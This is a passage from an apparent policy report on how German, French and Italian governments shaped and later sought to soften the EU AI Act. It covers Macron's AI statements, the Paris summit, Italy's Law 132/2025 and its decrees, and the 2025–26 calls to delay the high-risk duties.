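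Neither Voss nor his party's Bundestag group changed their views much when the party moved from opposition into government. The Bundestag group had found the AI Act too strict for model developers in 2023. They seem to differ more because of where they work. Voss spent years negotiating EU digital law, while the Bundestag group talks mostly about German competitiveness. But Voss has no vote on Germany's instructions to its diplomats, and there is no sign that he changed them.

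### What the change of chancellor altered

The sharpest change was on surveillance. In 2023 the government wanted a complete ban on live biometric identification, and Armand Zorn of the SPD asked whether Germany would go beyond the EU's limits. In June 2026 the SPD helped to vote down opposition motions for a ban. Coalition partners routinely reject opposition motions, so the SPD may not have changed its mind. But the FDP and the Greens, which had pressed for civil liberties in the previous coalition, were no longer in government, and the interior ministry had passed from the SPD to the CSU.

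Germany's position on frontier models changed much less. Wissing had already warned against making Europe the most strictly regulated market, and CDU/CSU members had agreed with him while in opposition, so Merz could ask for lighter rules without reversing Scholz's policy. Wildberger has since called for a global AI authority, and Germany has turned to building an AI safety institute. The joint paper contained nothing equivalent to either.

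## France: one president, changing prime ministers and ministers

French ministries disagree about EU law much as German ones do, but their disputes seldom end in an abstention. The economy ministry leads on digital law, and the culture, justice and interior ministries comment on its drafts. The General Secretariat for European Affairs (SGAE), an office under the prime minister, then works out a common position and sends it to France's diplomats in Brussels. If the ministries still can't agree, the prime minister's staff decide.

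The prime minister formally makes the final decision, but the president's advisers take part when he cares about a subject, and Macron has cared about AI since 2018, when he presented France's first national AI strategy. The digital minister has less influence than the title suggests, because the post is a junior one, normally attached to the economy ministry, and economy ministers have usually kept responsibility for part of digital policy. The economy minister, Roland Lescure, still had "digital sovereignty" in his title in April 2026, according to the record of the Sénat, the upper house of parliament.

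| Prime minister | Economy minister | Digital minister | French action on AI rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borne | Bruno Le Maire | Jean-Noël Barrot | Joint paper, criticism of the December 2023 deal |
| Attal | Bruno Le Maire | Vacant until February 2024, then Marina Ferrari | Attempt to delay the vote on the Act, then approval |
| Barnier | Antoine Armand | Clara Chappaz | Preparations for the Paris summit |
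| Bayrou | Éric Lombard | Clara Chappaz | Paris summit |
| Lecornu | Roland Lescure | Anne Le Hénanff | Support for delaying the high-risk duties |

The table leaves out Lecornu's first cabinet, which lasted less than a day in October 2025.

### Macron's statements in 2023

Macron did not oppose AI rules at first. In June 2023 he met people from companies including Meta and Google to discuss AI and the coming AI Act, and they left believing that he wanted a leading part in European and global regulation, BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported. A few days later, on 14 June, he visited VivaTech, a large technology fair in Paris. He complained there that Europe was too far behind in innovation and that "we're regulating too slowly", and he asked for "smart" rules, according to Newsday's *France's Macron wants to boost AI* (2023). He also called for "global regulation", according to DP Tribune's *France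 sees global A.I. regulation ideas by the end of this year* (2023).

Space Daily reported that Macron wanted the EU to pass its rules as soon as possible, but that the "worst scenario" for him was a Europe that regulated first and invested much less than the United States and China. Vanham and Gordon (2023), in *France President Emmanuel Macron isn’t worried about A.I. destroying humanity*, contrasted his wish to "invest like crazy" with the warnings about human extinction that American AI executives were giving in Washington.

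Macron visited VivaTech on the day the European Parliament adopted its strict text on foundation models. Mistral's Arthur Mensch told him there that the Parliament's discussions created a strong risk of hampering innovation, and asked how Europe would produce its own champions. Macron answered for 16 minutes, beginning with the 1.5 billion euros in the 2018 strategy, and said his priority was "to do things at the same time", according to French Tech Journal's *Macron Explains France's AI Strategy At Viva Tech* (2023). He could have wanted both investment and regulation and still accepted light duties for models.

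By November 2023 Macron had adopted the joint paper's main argument. On 17 November, a day before the press reported the paper, he told a start-up event in Paris by video that the law should "regulate the uses, rather than the technologies themselves". He said regulation had to be "controlled, not punitive", according to Manila Bulletin's *France's Macron warns against 'punitive' AI regulation* (2023).

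His Toulouse speech on 11 December, three days after negotiators began to wrap up their final session, is the best known of these statements and the easiest to misread. Macron objected to Europe regulating faster and harder than its competitors, and his comparison with Britain concerned foundation models. Brussels Signal's *EU’s AI regulation framework ‘not a good idea’, Macron says* (2023) overstated this objection by presenting it as a rejection of EU plans to regulate AI. He also asked for regular reviews of the law, so that the EU could change it if it drove away leading companies. The Commission partly met that request in February 2024, when it promised to take account of fast-moving model performance.

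The speech put him at odds with Thierry Breton, whom he had chosen as France's commissioner. In June 2023 Breton had argued that regulation gives start-ups the legal certainty they need to innovate. Both men wanted European AI companies, but they disagreed about whether regulatory duties hurt a young company more than uncertainty about what those duties will be.

Macron's ministers took the same position in different tones. Le Maire, who signed the Rome statement for France, wanted Europe to innovate before it regulated. Barrot responded more diplomatically to the December deal, saying France would study the compromise and make sure it preserved Europe's ability to develop its own AI. Neither minister called for scrapping the rules for high-risk AI.

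### What changed when the prime minister changed

Gabriel Attal replaced Élisabeth Borne as prime minister on 9 January 2024, while France was still resisting the AI Act. France kept resisting until Germany announced its support for the Act. Barrot had left the digital post in the reshuffle, and Attal did not fill it until after the vote on 2 February. France therefore settled its position on a major digital law without a digital minister, which suggests that the president's staff and Le Maire's ministry could do so on their own.

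Michel Barnier, who became prime minister in September 2024, came from outside Macron's camp, and Le Maire left the economy ministry after seven years. These changes should have been a better test of France's position on AI rules, but no important vote on AI came up before Barnier's government fell. Barnier moved the digital portfolio to the research ministry, added AI to its title and gave it to Clara Chappaz, who had run La French Tech, the government's programme for start-ups. His successor, François Bayrou, kept Chappaz and returned her post to the economy ministry. Her main task under both prime ministers was a summit that Macron had already announced.

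Anne Le Hénanff took over in October 2025, under Sébastien Lecornu. She belongs to Horizons, the party of former prime minister Édouard Philippe. She backed a one-year delay to the high-risk duties. This was consistent with France's earlier preference for lighter rules, but the delay applied to the part of the law that the joint paper had endorsed.

France's position on models changed most sharply between its 2022 Council presidency and the joint paper, and a change of prime minister does not explain that shift either. Borne had been in office for 18 months when the paper appeared in November 2023, and there is no sign that she initiated it. None of the four prime ministers who followed her visibly changed France's position on frontier rules.

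### The Paris AI Action Summit

Macron had his best opportunity to shape the international debate on 10 and 11 February 2025, when France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris. Earlier meetings at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024 had concentrated on the dangers of advanced AI. The French organisers widened the programme to five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI (which included safety), and global governance.

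On the eve of the summit, Macron announced 109 billion euros of investment in AI in France over the coming years, largely from private and foreign investors and mostly for data centres. He compared it to Stargate, the 500 billion dollar data centre plan announced in Washington weeks earlier. The comparison is fair relative to population, at roughly 1,500 dollars per inhabitant in each country, but both sums were pledges. Ursula von der Leyen added a European plan to mobilise 200 billion euros.

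About 60 countries and international organisations, including China and India, signed the summit's declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, which contained no binding duties. The signatories praised the earlier summits' work on safety but only noted the voluntary commitments companies had made there. In Seoul, 16 developers, including Mistral, had promised that by the Paris summit they would publish plans for handling severe risks from their models. Governments could have used the declaration to assess those plans or ask for better ones.

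The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit declaration, for different reasons. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government thought the declaration lacked practical detail on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Dario Amodei, head of the American developer Anthropic, called the summit a missed opportunity for reasons similar to Britain's.

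Macron told the summit that Europe had to simplify its rules and "resynchronise with the rest of the world", but that people would not trust AI without rules. This was close to what he had said at VivaTech. He did not ask to repeal the duties for frontier models, which were due to apply six months later. France had also just created a safety institute, INESIA, so it had not dropped AI safety altogether. But the government probably did not consider frontier risks urgent, since it gave them limited room at its own summit.

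France organised its G7 summit in Évian in June 2026 along similar lines. Macron's government invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Salesforce and Mistral to a working lunch with the leaders. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) saw this as continuing the Paris strategy of placing market leaders alongside states, in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The AI discussions covered supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents, and the leaders adopted a declaration on protecting children online.

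The G7 leaders did not mention the Hiroshima process in their final texts, although their digital ministers had updated its reporting framework in May. The joint paper had suggested the process as one model for its codes of conduct. Had the EU accepted that suggestion, its rules for frontier models would have rested partly on G7 principles that the leaders later left out of their texts.

### Authors, publishers and parliament

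The most persistent disagreement inside France is about training data. The economy ministry wanted to protect developers' trade secrets, while authors, publishers and the culture ministry wanted to know which works the developers had used. The AI Act requires a summary of training data, but a novelist usually can't tell from it whether a developer used a particular book. In March 2025 the French publishers' association and two authors' organisations sued Meta in Paris, accusing it of training its models on their members' books without permission.

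Chappaz and Culture Minister Rachida Dati brought developers and rights holders together for talks that spring, but the two sides did not reach an agreement. Senators from the right to the Communists then proposed shifting the burden of proof to developers. Under their bill, a court would presume that a developer had used a protected work if there was a plausible sign of it, for instance in the model's output, unless the developer proved otherwise. The Sénat (2026) had the bill on its agenda for 8 April.

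The bill would let France put pressure on model developers without amending the AI Act. French courts decide copyright cases, and a presumption of use would give every developer a reason to keep and disclose better records. Mistral, the national champion, would face the same presumption as its American rivals, so the French law could be harder on it than the transparency duty that French negotiators found too broad in January 2024.

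Some of the complaints came from Macron's own allies. Erwan Balanant, a deputy from the centrist MoDem, told the government that AI copies without permission and that France was legitimising a digital Wild West. The leader of the Green group applauded him (Assemblée nationale, *Intelligence artificielle*). Balanant's group had also obtained a debate on France's and Europe's AI strategy three weeks after the Paris summit. Industry minister Marc Ferracci answered for the government in the debate (Assemblée nationale, *Troisième séance du mardi 04 mars 2025*, 2025).

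Parliament's reports have expressed less alarm about European competitiveness than the ministers have, or have at least given more attention to other remedies. In November 2024 its joint science office recommended putting the global governance of AI under the United Nations. Three members, from the National Rally, the Republicans and the Socialists, wrote the report, so the idea had support well beyond the left. A Sénat report from the 2025–26 session covered unequal investment, the mixed results of aid to small companies, support for open source, the AI Act's staggered timetable and lobbying.

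### What the 2027 election could change

Macron cannot run for a third consecutive term, and the first round of the election to replace him is in April 2027. When seven candidates met at the employers' federation Medef in August 2026, they mainly discussed the economy, pensions and public debt, and AI was a minor subject, according to Youboox's *Who next?* (2026). On 4 December, 134 days before the vote, five candidates met for a debate on AI, which RTL's *EN DIRECT* (2026) announced as a chance to compare their visions of the technology.

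The five were Marine Le Pen of the National Rally, Édouard Philippe, Gabriel Attal, Bruno Retailleau of the Republicans and Raphaël Glucksmann, who represents the Socialists and his own party, Place publique. Much of the discussion was about using AI in government. LCP's *Ce qu'il faut retenir du débat présidentiel sur l'IA* (2026) reported that Retailleau promised to use AI to cut 150,000 civil service posts, Le Pen wanted to make civil servants more productive without compulsory dismissals, and Glucksmann wanted AI and robots to help pay for the welfare state.

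All five candidates wanted "sovereign" AI but disagreed about taxing the technology and about EU digital rules, according to Loupia's *Quelle IA souveraine veulent les candidats à la présidentielle ?* (2026). Euronews' *What AI policy for France's next president?* (2026) also described a clash over how to achieve technological sovereignty and over Europe's role in it. EU digital rules include laws on social media, data and online markets, so a candidate can oppose some of them without having a view on how developers should test frontier models.

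The parties had been a little more specific in Marseille in September. *IA : le débat ne fait que commencer*, an article in the left-wing magazine *Regards*, summed up the division as more regulation on the left and more freedom for entrepreneurs on the right. Socialist leader Olivier Faure proposed an international scientific body modelled on the UN's climate panel, regular conferences to agree common rules, and an authority able to assess the risks of AI systems. Manuel Bompard of the radical-left La France insoumise also wanted international regulation and criticised France for staying out of a UN working group on AI.

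The Green MEP David Cormand came closest to making the case for strict frontier rules when he spoke in a television debate of an "existential risk" to civilisation and democracy. *il y a un risque existentiel pour notre civilisation et notre démocratie* (Poussart, 2026) reported the debate in October. Cormand was judging the danger and did not commit his party to particular duties for developers.

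The National Rally has talked more about Europe's weakness in AI than about safety. Its representative in Marseille, Alexandre Loubet, wanted France to specialise in fields where it has an advantage, such as robotics. Mathilde Androuët, a party MEP, had sponsored a conference on AI in February 2025, whose proceedings (Patriots for Europe Foundation, 2025) include a chapter on Europe as a lagging spectator. Neither contribution amounts to a position on the AI Act's rules for AI models.

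Attal and Philippe have more of a record, but it commits them to little. Attal's government approved the Act after trying to delay the vote. Philippe left office before the Commission proposed the law, but a minister from his party has since backed postponing part of it. Either could easily continue Macron's policy.

A president from another party could quickly change France's instructions to its diplomats if parliament accepted a prime minister who agreed with the president. Otherwise, the SGAE would answer to a prime minister with a separate agenda, and the president could lose control of the details of EU law. Faure's proposal would face a different obstacle, because although a French authority could study frontier models and publish its findings, only the Commission could use the AI Act to make a developer change a model.

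## Italy: the Meloni government and its 2025 AI law

Less than two years after Italy's government opposed binding rules for foundation models, it got parliament to pass the EU's first comprehensive national AI law. Law 132/2025 sets rules for how doctors, employers, judges and civil servants may use AI, and makes it a crime to spread harmful deepfakes. It leaves the regulation of large-model developers to the AI Act. This is largely consistent with the government's earlier position in the joint paper, which called for regulating uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

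Few people run AI policy in Giorgia Meloni's government. Two undersecretaries work in her office: Alessio Butti handles digital policy and Alfredo Mantovano handles cybersecurity. Adolfo Urso heads the industry ministry. Butti and Urso belong to Meloni's party, Brothers of Italy, and her coalition partners, the League and Forza Italia, hold none of the three posts. Italy's ministers therefore had less to bargain over than Germany's.

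### The G7 presidency and the reasons for a national law

Urso has treated AI mainly as a way to make Italian manufacturers more productive. In March 2024 he and Butti chaired meetings of G7 industry and digital ministers in Verona and Trento, where the use of AI by small companies and public authorities was high on the agenda.

Meloni added a moral argument by inviting Pope Francis to the G7 summit in Apulia that June, where he told the leaders that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. The leaders agreed on an action plan for AI at work and a label for companies that follow the Hiroshima code of conduct. Neither was binding on developers, so Meloni could warn about the dangers of AI without departing from the joint paper.

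Her government has kept to this language. When the cabinet approved two draft decrees under the law in June 2026, it said that AI is a resource only if an ethical and humanistic vision governs it (Consiglio dei Ministri, *Comunicato stampa del CdM n. 177/2026*, 2026).

The AI Act requires each member state to name supervisory authorities and set penalties, so Italy needed some legislation, but a short law would have been enough. The cabinet instead approved a broad bill on 23 April 2024, a month before the Council adopted the AI Act and while Italy held the G7 presidency. The timing suggests that Meloni wanted a national achievement to present. Mantovano later described the finished package in those terms, calling Italy "the first nation" with comprehensive national rules on AI, as Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* reported.

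Concern about deepfakes was another motive for the bill. In March 2024 the press reported that Meloni was seeking 100,000 euros in damages from two men accused of putting her face into pornographic videos. The bill would probably have covered deepfakes even without her case, since many governments were then considering similar offences.

### Seventeen months from cabinet to final vote

Meloni and her justice minister, Carlo Nordio, presented the bill to the Senate in May 2024, according to the Senato della Repubblica's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025). The committees discussed it twice in June and did not return to it until late October.

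On 5 November the European Commission sent Italy a detailed opinion. It asked the government to use the AI Act's definitions and objected to provisions that overlapped with the Act or restricted AI systems the Act does not treat as high-risk. It also pointed out that the authorities supervising AI in policing, migration and the courts must be as independent as data protection authorities.

Parliament followed the Commission on much of this in the final text. The law takes its definitions of AI systems and models directly from the AI Act, and Article 1 requires courts and officials to interpret the law in line with the Act. Parliament also dropped a planned duty to label AI-generated media content, which would have duplicated an EU rule. The chapter that contained this duty still has "protection of users" in its title, although its only remaining article concerns copyright. Parliament did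 not follow the Commission on professional work, where lawyers and others may still use AI only to support work that remains mainly their own, whatever the system's level of risk.

The Senate passed the bill on 20 March 2025, and the Chamber of Deputies passed an amended version on 25 June by 136 votes to 94, with five abstentions. The Chamber had removed a requirement to run AI systems for public use on servers in Italy. Because of the amendments, the bill returned to the Senate, which gave final approval on 17 September by 77 votes to 55, with two abstentions. The law entered into force on 10 October.

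The Democratic Party, the largest opposition party, voted no because it thought the bill lacked funding, protection for workers and security for sensitive data. It also thought the text might be out of date from the start, according to Deputati PD's *DDL sull'intelligenza artificiale* (2025), a briefing from the party's deputies. The data complaint very probably concerned the deleted server requirement.

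The complaint about money can be checked against the law's official text, published on 25 September in Italy's official journal (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2025). Article 27 requires public bodies to apply the law with their existing staff and funds. The only exception is 300,000 euros a year, for two years, for AI experiments at the foreign ministry.

### What the 28 articles contain

| Subject | Articles | Main provisions |
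|---|---|---|
| Principles | 1–6 | Human control, transparency and cybersecurity; parental consent for children under 14; exemptions for national security and defence |
| Health | 7–10 | Doctors make the decisions; patients have a right to know about AI; easier use of health data for research |
| Work and professions | 11–13 | Employers inform workers, and professionals inform clients, about the AI they use |
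| Administration and courts | 14, 15, 17 | Officials stay responsible for decisions; judges alone interpret the law and weigh evidence |
| Training data | 16 | Instruction to the government to write rules on data and algorithms for training |
| Cybersecurity, strategy and supervision | 18–20 | A national strategy at least every two years; two government agencies as AI authorities |
| Money | 21–23 | Foreign ministry experiments; tax and education measures; up to 1 billion euros of venture capital |
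| Further decrees | 24 | Instructions on supervision, police use, crimes and liability |
| Copyright | 25 | Protection for works made with AI if they result from the author's intellectual work |
| Crimes | 26 | The deepfake offence and higher sentences for other crimes committed with AI |
| Final provisions | 27–28 | No new spending; changes to cybersecurity law |

Children under 14 need a parent's consent to use AI, while those aged 14 to 17 can consent to the use of their own data if the provider explains that use clearly. The law doesn't specify how providers should check age, so a lot will depend on the checks that companies already use under data protection law.

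Under the deepfake offence, a person who causes unjust harm by spreading falsified images, video or voices that can deceive people, without the victim's consent, faces one to five years in prison. Prosecutors normally need a complaint from the victim, but can act without one if, for example, someone targets a public authority because of its work. The offence applies to whoever spreads the fake, not to the company whose model produced it.

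The law allows developers to copy online works for AI training under Italy's existing rules on text and data mining, which let rights holders opt out of most commercial copying. It also makes ignoring those limits a crime. The basic fine for that group of copyright offences is 51 to 2,065 euros, too small to deter a large developer, but a conviction could help an author who sues for damages.

The 1 billion euros comes from an existing venture capital fund. Article 23 authorises investments of up to that total in companies working on AI, cybersecurity, quantum technology and telecoms, so AI companies will get only a part. The fund can buy stakes in start-ups and larger companies, and its stated aim is to develop them into "national technological champions". In 2023 Italy had no company comparable to Mistral to protect, and Article 23 was an attempt to create one. The amount is modest for that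 purpose, since ASML paid more for its stake in Mistral alone.

### Frontier models and the promise of no new duties

Law 132 covers general-purpose models, because Article 2 defines "AI models" by reference to the AI Act's definition of them. It has no separate tier for the most capable models and does not mention systemic risk or a computing threshold. Article 3 requires developers of general-purpose models to respect human autonomy, prevent harm and use sound data. It also calls for cybersecurity throughout the life of every such model, whereas the AI Act requires this only of models with systemic risk.

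For developers, these principles are closer to guidance than to enforceable rules, though the duties they describe are considerable. Article 3 also states that the law creates no new obligations beyond the AI Act for AI systems and general-purpose models, and the law provides no penalty for breaching the principles.

The promise of no new duties holds for frontier developers, whose duties come entirely from the EU, but it is less accurate for everyone else. Unlike the AI Act, the Italian law requires architects to inform clients about the software used on their projects, and requires parental consent for a 13-year-old to use a chatbot. The government can reply that Article 3 only promises no new duties "for" systems and models, and that these duties fall on people. That is a fair reading of the words, but it makes little practical difference to a company that has to obtain parental consent.

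Two provisions may affect model developers indirectly. Article 5 directs the state to steer its purchasing platforms so that public bodies can prefer suppliers that keep strategic data in Italy and models with high standards of security and transparent training. As a customer, the government therefore has some influence over developers. Article 8 makes development easier by letting public and non-profit researchers, and private companies working with them, reuse health data without fresh consent once they have removed direct identifiers. The permitted purposes include building "base models" (foundation models). Those reusing the data must notify the data protection authority, which has 30 days to stop them.

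### Government agencies or an independent regulator

The government put two of its own agencies in charge of AI. The Agency for Digital Italy (AgID) promotes AI and is the notifying authority. The National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN) supervises and inspects systems on the market, imposes fines and represents Italy in dealings with the EU. Three independent financial regulators supervise certain high-risk AI in banking and insurance, such as credit scoring.

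Both agencies answer to the prime minister's office. A committee coordinates them, and its permanent members are the heads of the two agencies and of the office's digital department. The AI Act requires national authorities to work independently and impartially, and critics doubted that agencies under political direction could do so when the government itself uses AI. The argument for using the agencies is that ACN already had technical staff and experience with security incidents, and that a new regulator would have cost money the government did not want to spend.

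Pasquale Stanzione, president of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, had proposed the Garante for the job in March 2024. Parliament elects the authority's board. The Garante had already acted against AI developers. In March 2023 it became the first national regulator to suspend ChatGPT temporarily, over data collection, age checks and the information given to users (Michelin, 2026, *Sull’AI l’Italia punta al penale e preoccupa le Big Tech*). OpenAI made changes and the service returned within weeks. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI 15 million euros, which the company called disproportionate and challenged.

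The Garante moved even faster against DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025. It asked what personal data the company collected, and DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to it. The Garante then ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. The procedure took about two days.

The Garante, the data protection authority that the government passed over, has taken Italy's most forceful steps against developers of large models. It relied on data protection law each time and still can, because Law 132 leaves its powers intact. It can stop a developer from processing Italians' data, but it can't demand a test of whether a model helps people build weapons. A government keen on AI investment could also use the Garante's record against it, since companies may fear a regulator that suspends first and negotiates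 afterwards.

The Garante eventually gained a smaller role. The government's draft decree on supervision made it the market surveillance authority for high-risk AI used in policing, migration, justice and democratic processes, the areas where the Commission had insisted on an independent authority. Germany refused to give its data protection authorities a comparable role.

The government sent the draft to parliament on 3 July 2026 without waiting for the Garante's opinion. The minister for relations with parliament cited urgency in his covering letter, which the Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026) reproduces. The opinions of AgID and ACN were also missing.

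The Garante approved the draft eleven days later, with conditions. In its *Parere su uno schema di decreto legislativo di adeguamento della normativa interna* (2026), it asked for the same power to issue guidelines as the other authorities, and for a role in AI testing schemes that use personal data. It also called its funding insufficient, and the decree provided no new money. An authority with legal independence but too few staff may not supervise police AI any better than a government agency.

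### The decrees due by October 2026

Law 132 gave the government twelve months, until 10 October 2026, to fill in the details by decree. The government adopted two decrees, the second three days before the deadline.

| Task in Law 132 | Decree | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Police use, crimes and liability (Article 24) | 160/2026, of 9 September | 30 September 2026 |
| Supervision, penalties, education and work (Article 24) | 179/2026, of 7 October | 23 October 2026 |
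| Rules on data, algorithms and methods for training (Article 16) | No separate decree | – |

The Article 16 decree was supposed to set out the rights and duties of anyone who uses data to train AI, with compensation and penalties for breaches. The draft of Decree 179 relied only on Article 24. Parliament had allowed sixty extra days if an Article 16 draft was before it as the deadline approached, but there is no sign of one. Decree 179 does contain one provision on the same subject, which extends trade-secret protection to the data and algorithms used to train AI, as Studio Cataldi's *L'attuazione italiana dell'AI Act* (2026) noted.

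According to the Garante's account of the draft, the protection covers model architectures and training procedures if they meet the usual conditions for a trade secret. It should not stop the Commission from demanding information under the AI Act. On training data, Italy has so far done more for developers than for authors, because the protection does not help authors find out whether a developer copied their books, and the provision that would have helped them is missing.

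Decree 179 also gives ACN the powers it needs to supervise AI systems, including unannounced inspections. The decree applies to the same companies as the AI Act, including providers of general-purpose models, but according to the government's explanatory report, it leaves the AI Office's powers unchanged.

Decree 160 is much tougher. It adds Article 437-bis to the criminal code, alongside an old offence of omitting safety equipment at work. A person who endangers life or physical safety by failing to take the safety or human-oversight measures required for a high-risk AI system faces one to five years in prison. The maximum rises to eight years if the failure endangers the security of the state, according to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026). Tampering with a high-risk system carries two to six years,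 or three to ten in cases involving state security.

Under the decree, people who sue for damages can also obtain technical documents about the system and claim directly from the insurer, and courts presume that a breach of the rules caused the harm. Police may use live biometric identification in listed cases with a judge's or prosecutor's authorisation, but may not build face databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the web.

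Companies worried most about the prison sentences. Michelin called the decree a second layer of regulation on top of the EU's, and noted that the same cabinet meeting on 4 August had approved measures to attract data centres. Meta said it fully shared the decree's goal but sent the Chamber a memo of criticisms and recommendations, *Dlgs di adeguamento della normativa nazionale alle disposizioni dell’AI Act* (2026). Ferrari (2026), writing about the June drafts, was less worried and said the government was adapting Italian law to the AI Act, not creating a parallel regime.

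Both descriptions are partly right. The safety measures come from the AI Act, so complying with EU law should be enough to avoid prosecution under Article 437-bis. But Italy has added possible prison terms for managers to the fines that companies face under the AI Act. The offence may have little practical effect until the first postponed high-risk duties apply.

Article 437-bis is also hard to explain by the interests of Italian companies, and Italy's long habit of using criminal law to enforce safety is a better explanation. The article does not apply to OpenAI or Mistral as developers of general-purpose models, but it can apply to an Italian manufacturer or hospital that neglects a high-risk system. If the government had followed domestic industry, it would more likely have been lenient with such organisations and strict with foreign model developers.

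### The parties and the 2027 election

The coalition parties have not openly disagreed over frontier models. They came closest to a dispute over AI in April 2023, when the League's leader, Matteo Salvini, called the suspension of ChatGPT disproportionate, but he was criticising the Garante rather than his partners. Salvini's objection and the joint paper seven months later both favoured fewer restrictions on large models. Brothers of Italy combines that view with support for tough sentences for misuse. Forza Italia, a pro-business party, has had no visible reason to dissent.

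Some critics on the left distrust the government's enthusiasm for the AI Act because of its record. Padella (2026), in *AI Act all'italiana*, recalled that the government had once opposed stronger safeguards in the Act, and thought this reason enough to read the decrees closely. The Democratic Party, however, opposed Law 132 over money, jobs and data. It did not ask for stricter duties on frontier developers, which an Italian law could hardly have imposed under the AI Act.

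The next general election is due by late 2027, close to the start of the high-risk duties on 2 December. A new government could change the supervisory decree without a new law, because Italian rules allow corrections for two years after such a decree takes effect. It could also move supervision from ACN to an independent body, but parliament would have to amend Law 132.

A government led by the Democratic Party would influence frontier models through the Council, as Meloni's does. It might well be friendlier to the model rules, since Brando Benifei belongs to that party. But he argued for those rules as a negotiator for the European Parliament, and in government his party would also have to answer to the manufacturers and small businesses that Urso has courted since 2022.

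## The calls to pause and soften the AI Act, 2025 to 2026

While Italy was finishing its national AI law, other governments were asking the EU to postpone parts of the AI Act. The requests began in spring 2025 and led to the digital omnibus of July 2026. Nearly all the changes the governments obtained concerned the rules for high-risk systems, the part of the Act that France, Germany and Italy had endorsed in the joint paper.

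### The first requests, May to September 2025

In May 2025 the press reported that the Commission was considering a "stop-the-clock" law, which would change only when duties begin. Jonas Andrulis of Aleph Alpha told Sifted, a news site about European start-ups, that he welcomed any effort to reduce bureaucracy. Marianne Tordeux-Bitker of France Digitale, which lobbies for start-ups and their investors, objected that companies had been adapting to the Act for over a year. She called reopening it "completely contemptuous of businesses".

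Poland, which then held the Council presidency, took up the idea in a note to ministers. The note proposed delaying the AI Act and other digital laws wherever technical standards were missing, according to Bertuzzi's *Poland puts pausing enforcement of the AI Act on EU ministers' table* (2025). When the ministers met in Luxembourg on 6 June, Karsten Wildberger, who had been Germany's digital minister for a month, said Germany would be open to longer deadlines because the standards were late, heise online's *AI Regulation* reported. Those standards are for high-risk systems, so his argument did not apply to the rules for AI models, which were due to take effect eight weeks later.

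Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, replied that the EU should not rule out postponing parts of the Act if the standards were not ready in time. She also complained that talk of a delay was already making companies less willing to prepare.

Companies asked for more than Wildberger did. Andrews reports in *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear* that CCIA Europe, a lobby group for large technology companies, argued that the August deadline for general-purpose models left too little time because the code of practice was still missing. In July the heads of about 40 European companies, including ASML, Philips and Mistral, asked Commission President Ursula von der Leyen for a two-year pause, PYMNTS reported. Their letter covered both high-risk systems and models. The Commission did not grant the pause, and the duties for model providers began on schedule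 on 2 August.

France joined Germany at the end of that month. In the economic agenda they adopted in Toulon, the two governments promised a joint proposal to simplify EU rules on AI, cybersecurity and data, according to Agence Europe's *Emmanuel Macron and Friedrich Merz reject any foreign interference*. They did not yet specify which AI rules. On 22 September Yvo Volman, a Commission director, told members of the European Parliament that an overall moratorium was "not on the table", Euronews (2025) reported. His wording left room for a partial one.

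### Germany's amendment list and the Berlin summit

Germany sent Brussels its detailed requests on 23 October 2025, after weeks of negotiation between ministries. heise online's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules* described the requests as a paper of more than ten pages on several digital laws, with an especially long section on the AI Act. Germany mainly asked for a one-year delay to all high-risk duties, both for listed uses such as hiring and for AI in regulated products.

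Germany also wanted to delete the fundamental-rights impact assessment, in which public bodies and some companies examine, before using a high-risk system, how it could affect people. It also asked to extend to every small and medium-sized company a concession that the Act reserves for firms with fewer than ten employees. The concession only allows a simpler quality management system, so heise online overstated the effect when it reported that the change would have exempted 99 per cent of EU companies from many duties. The Commission soon proposed the same extension.

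In one request directly about frontier models, the German government asked for new criteria for deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risk, so that the decision would depend on more than computing power. This was a shift from 2023, when Germany had rejected a separate upper tier for such models altogether. Better criteria might remove a large model with modest abilities from the tier, which could help a developer such as Mistral, or they might add a small model with dangerous abilities. The Commission can already consider other factors when it makes its own decision to place a model in the upper tier, so the practical difference would have depended on the wording.

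Germany also asked for the Act's research exemption to cover tests in real-world conditions, a change that could have affected models less visibly. heise online warned that this could undermine the law, because developers can describe any model training as research and the exemption is not limited to research institutions. In written comments the following February, Germany added that researchers who release a general-purpose model as open source should not count as placing it on the market. That would have spared university laboratories the duties of a model provider, but without a clear definition of a researcher, companies might have claimed the same treatment.

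On 18 November, a day before the Commission was due to present its proposal, Macron and Merz held a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin. Anne Le Hénanff, France's digital minister, said there that both governments supported a 12-month delay of the high-risk rules (Brandstätter, 2025, *12-month delay for EU AI Act’s high-risk regime*). She argued that the Act had "too many uncertainties" and that Europe should not hold back its companies while the United States and China led. The statement came too late to shape the proposal, but it showed the Commission that states with a third of the EU's population would back a delay.

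Wildberger went further than the argument about late standards. Armangau and Genovese (2025) reported in *France and Germany support simplification push for digital rules* that he favoured a "learn-by-mistakes" approach, in which companies build products first and then check carefully that they are safe. This is reasonable for a translation app but harder to defend for software that rejects loan or job applications, because the people harmed by its mistakes did not choose to use it.

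### Late standards and the objections to waiting

The practical case for a delay was strong. Under the AI Act, a company must train a hiring system on suitable data and let people oversee it, but technical standards set the measurements and tests. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies. Without one, it has to devise its own evidence and hope that the authority accepts it. European standards bodies had not finished the standards, and the Commission later missed its own deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Caroline Stage Olsen, Denmark's digital minister, asked what the point of the rules was if companies could not comply with them. "It's our fault if we're not ready," she told Agence Europe (Stieffatre, *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause*).

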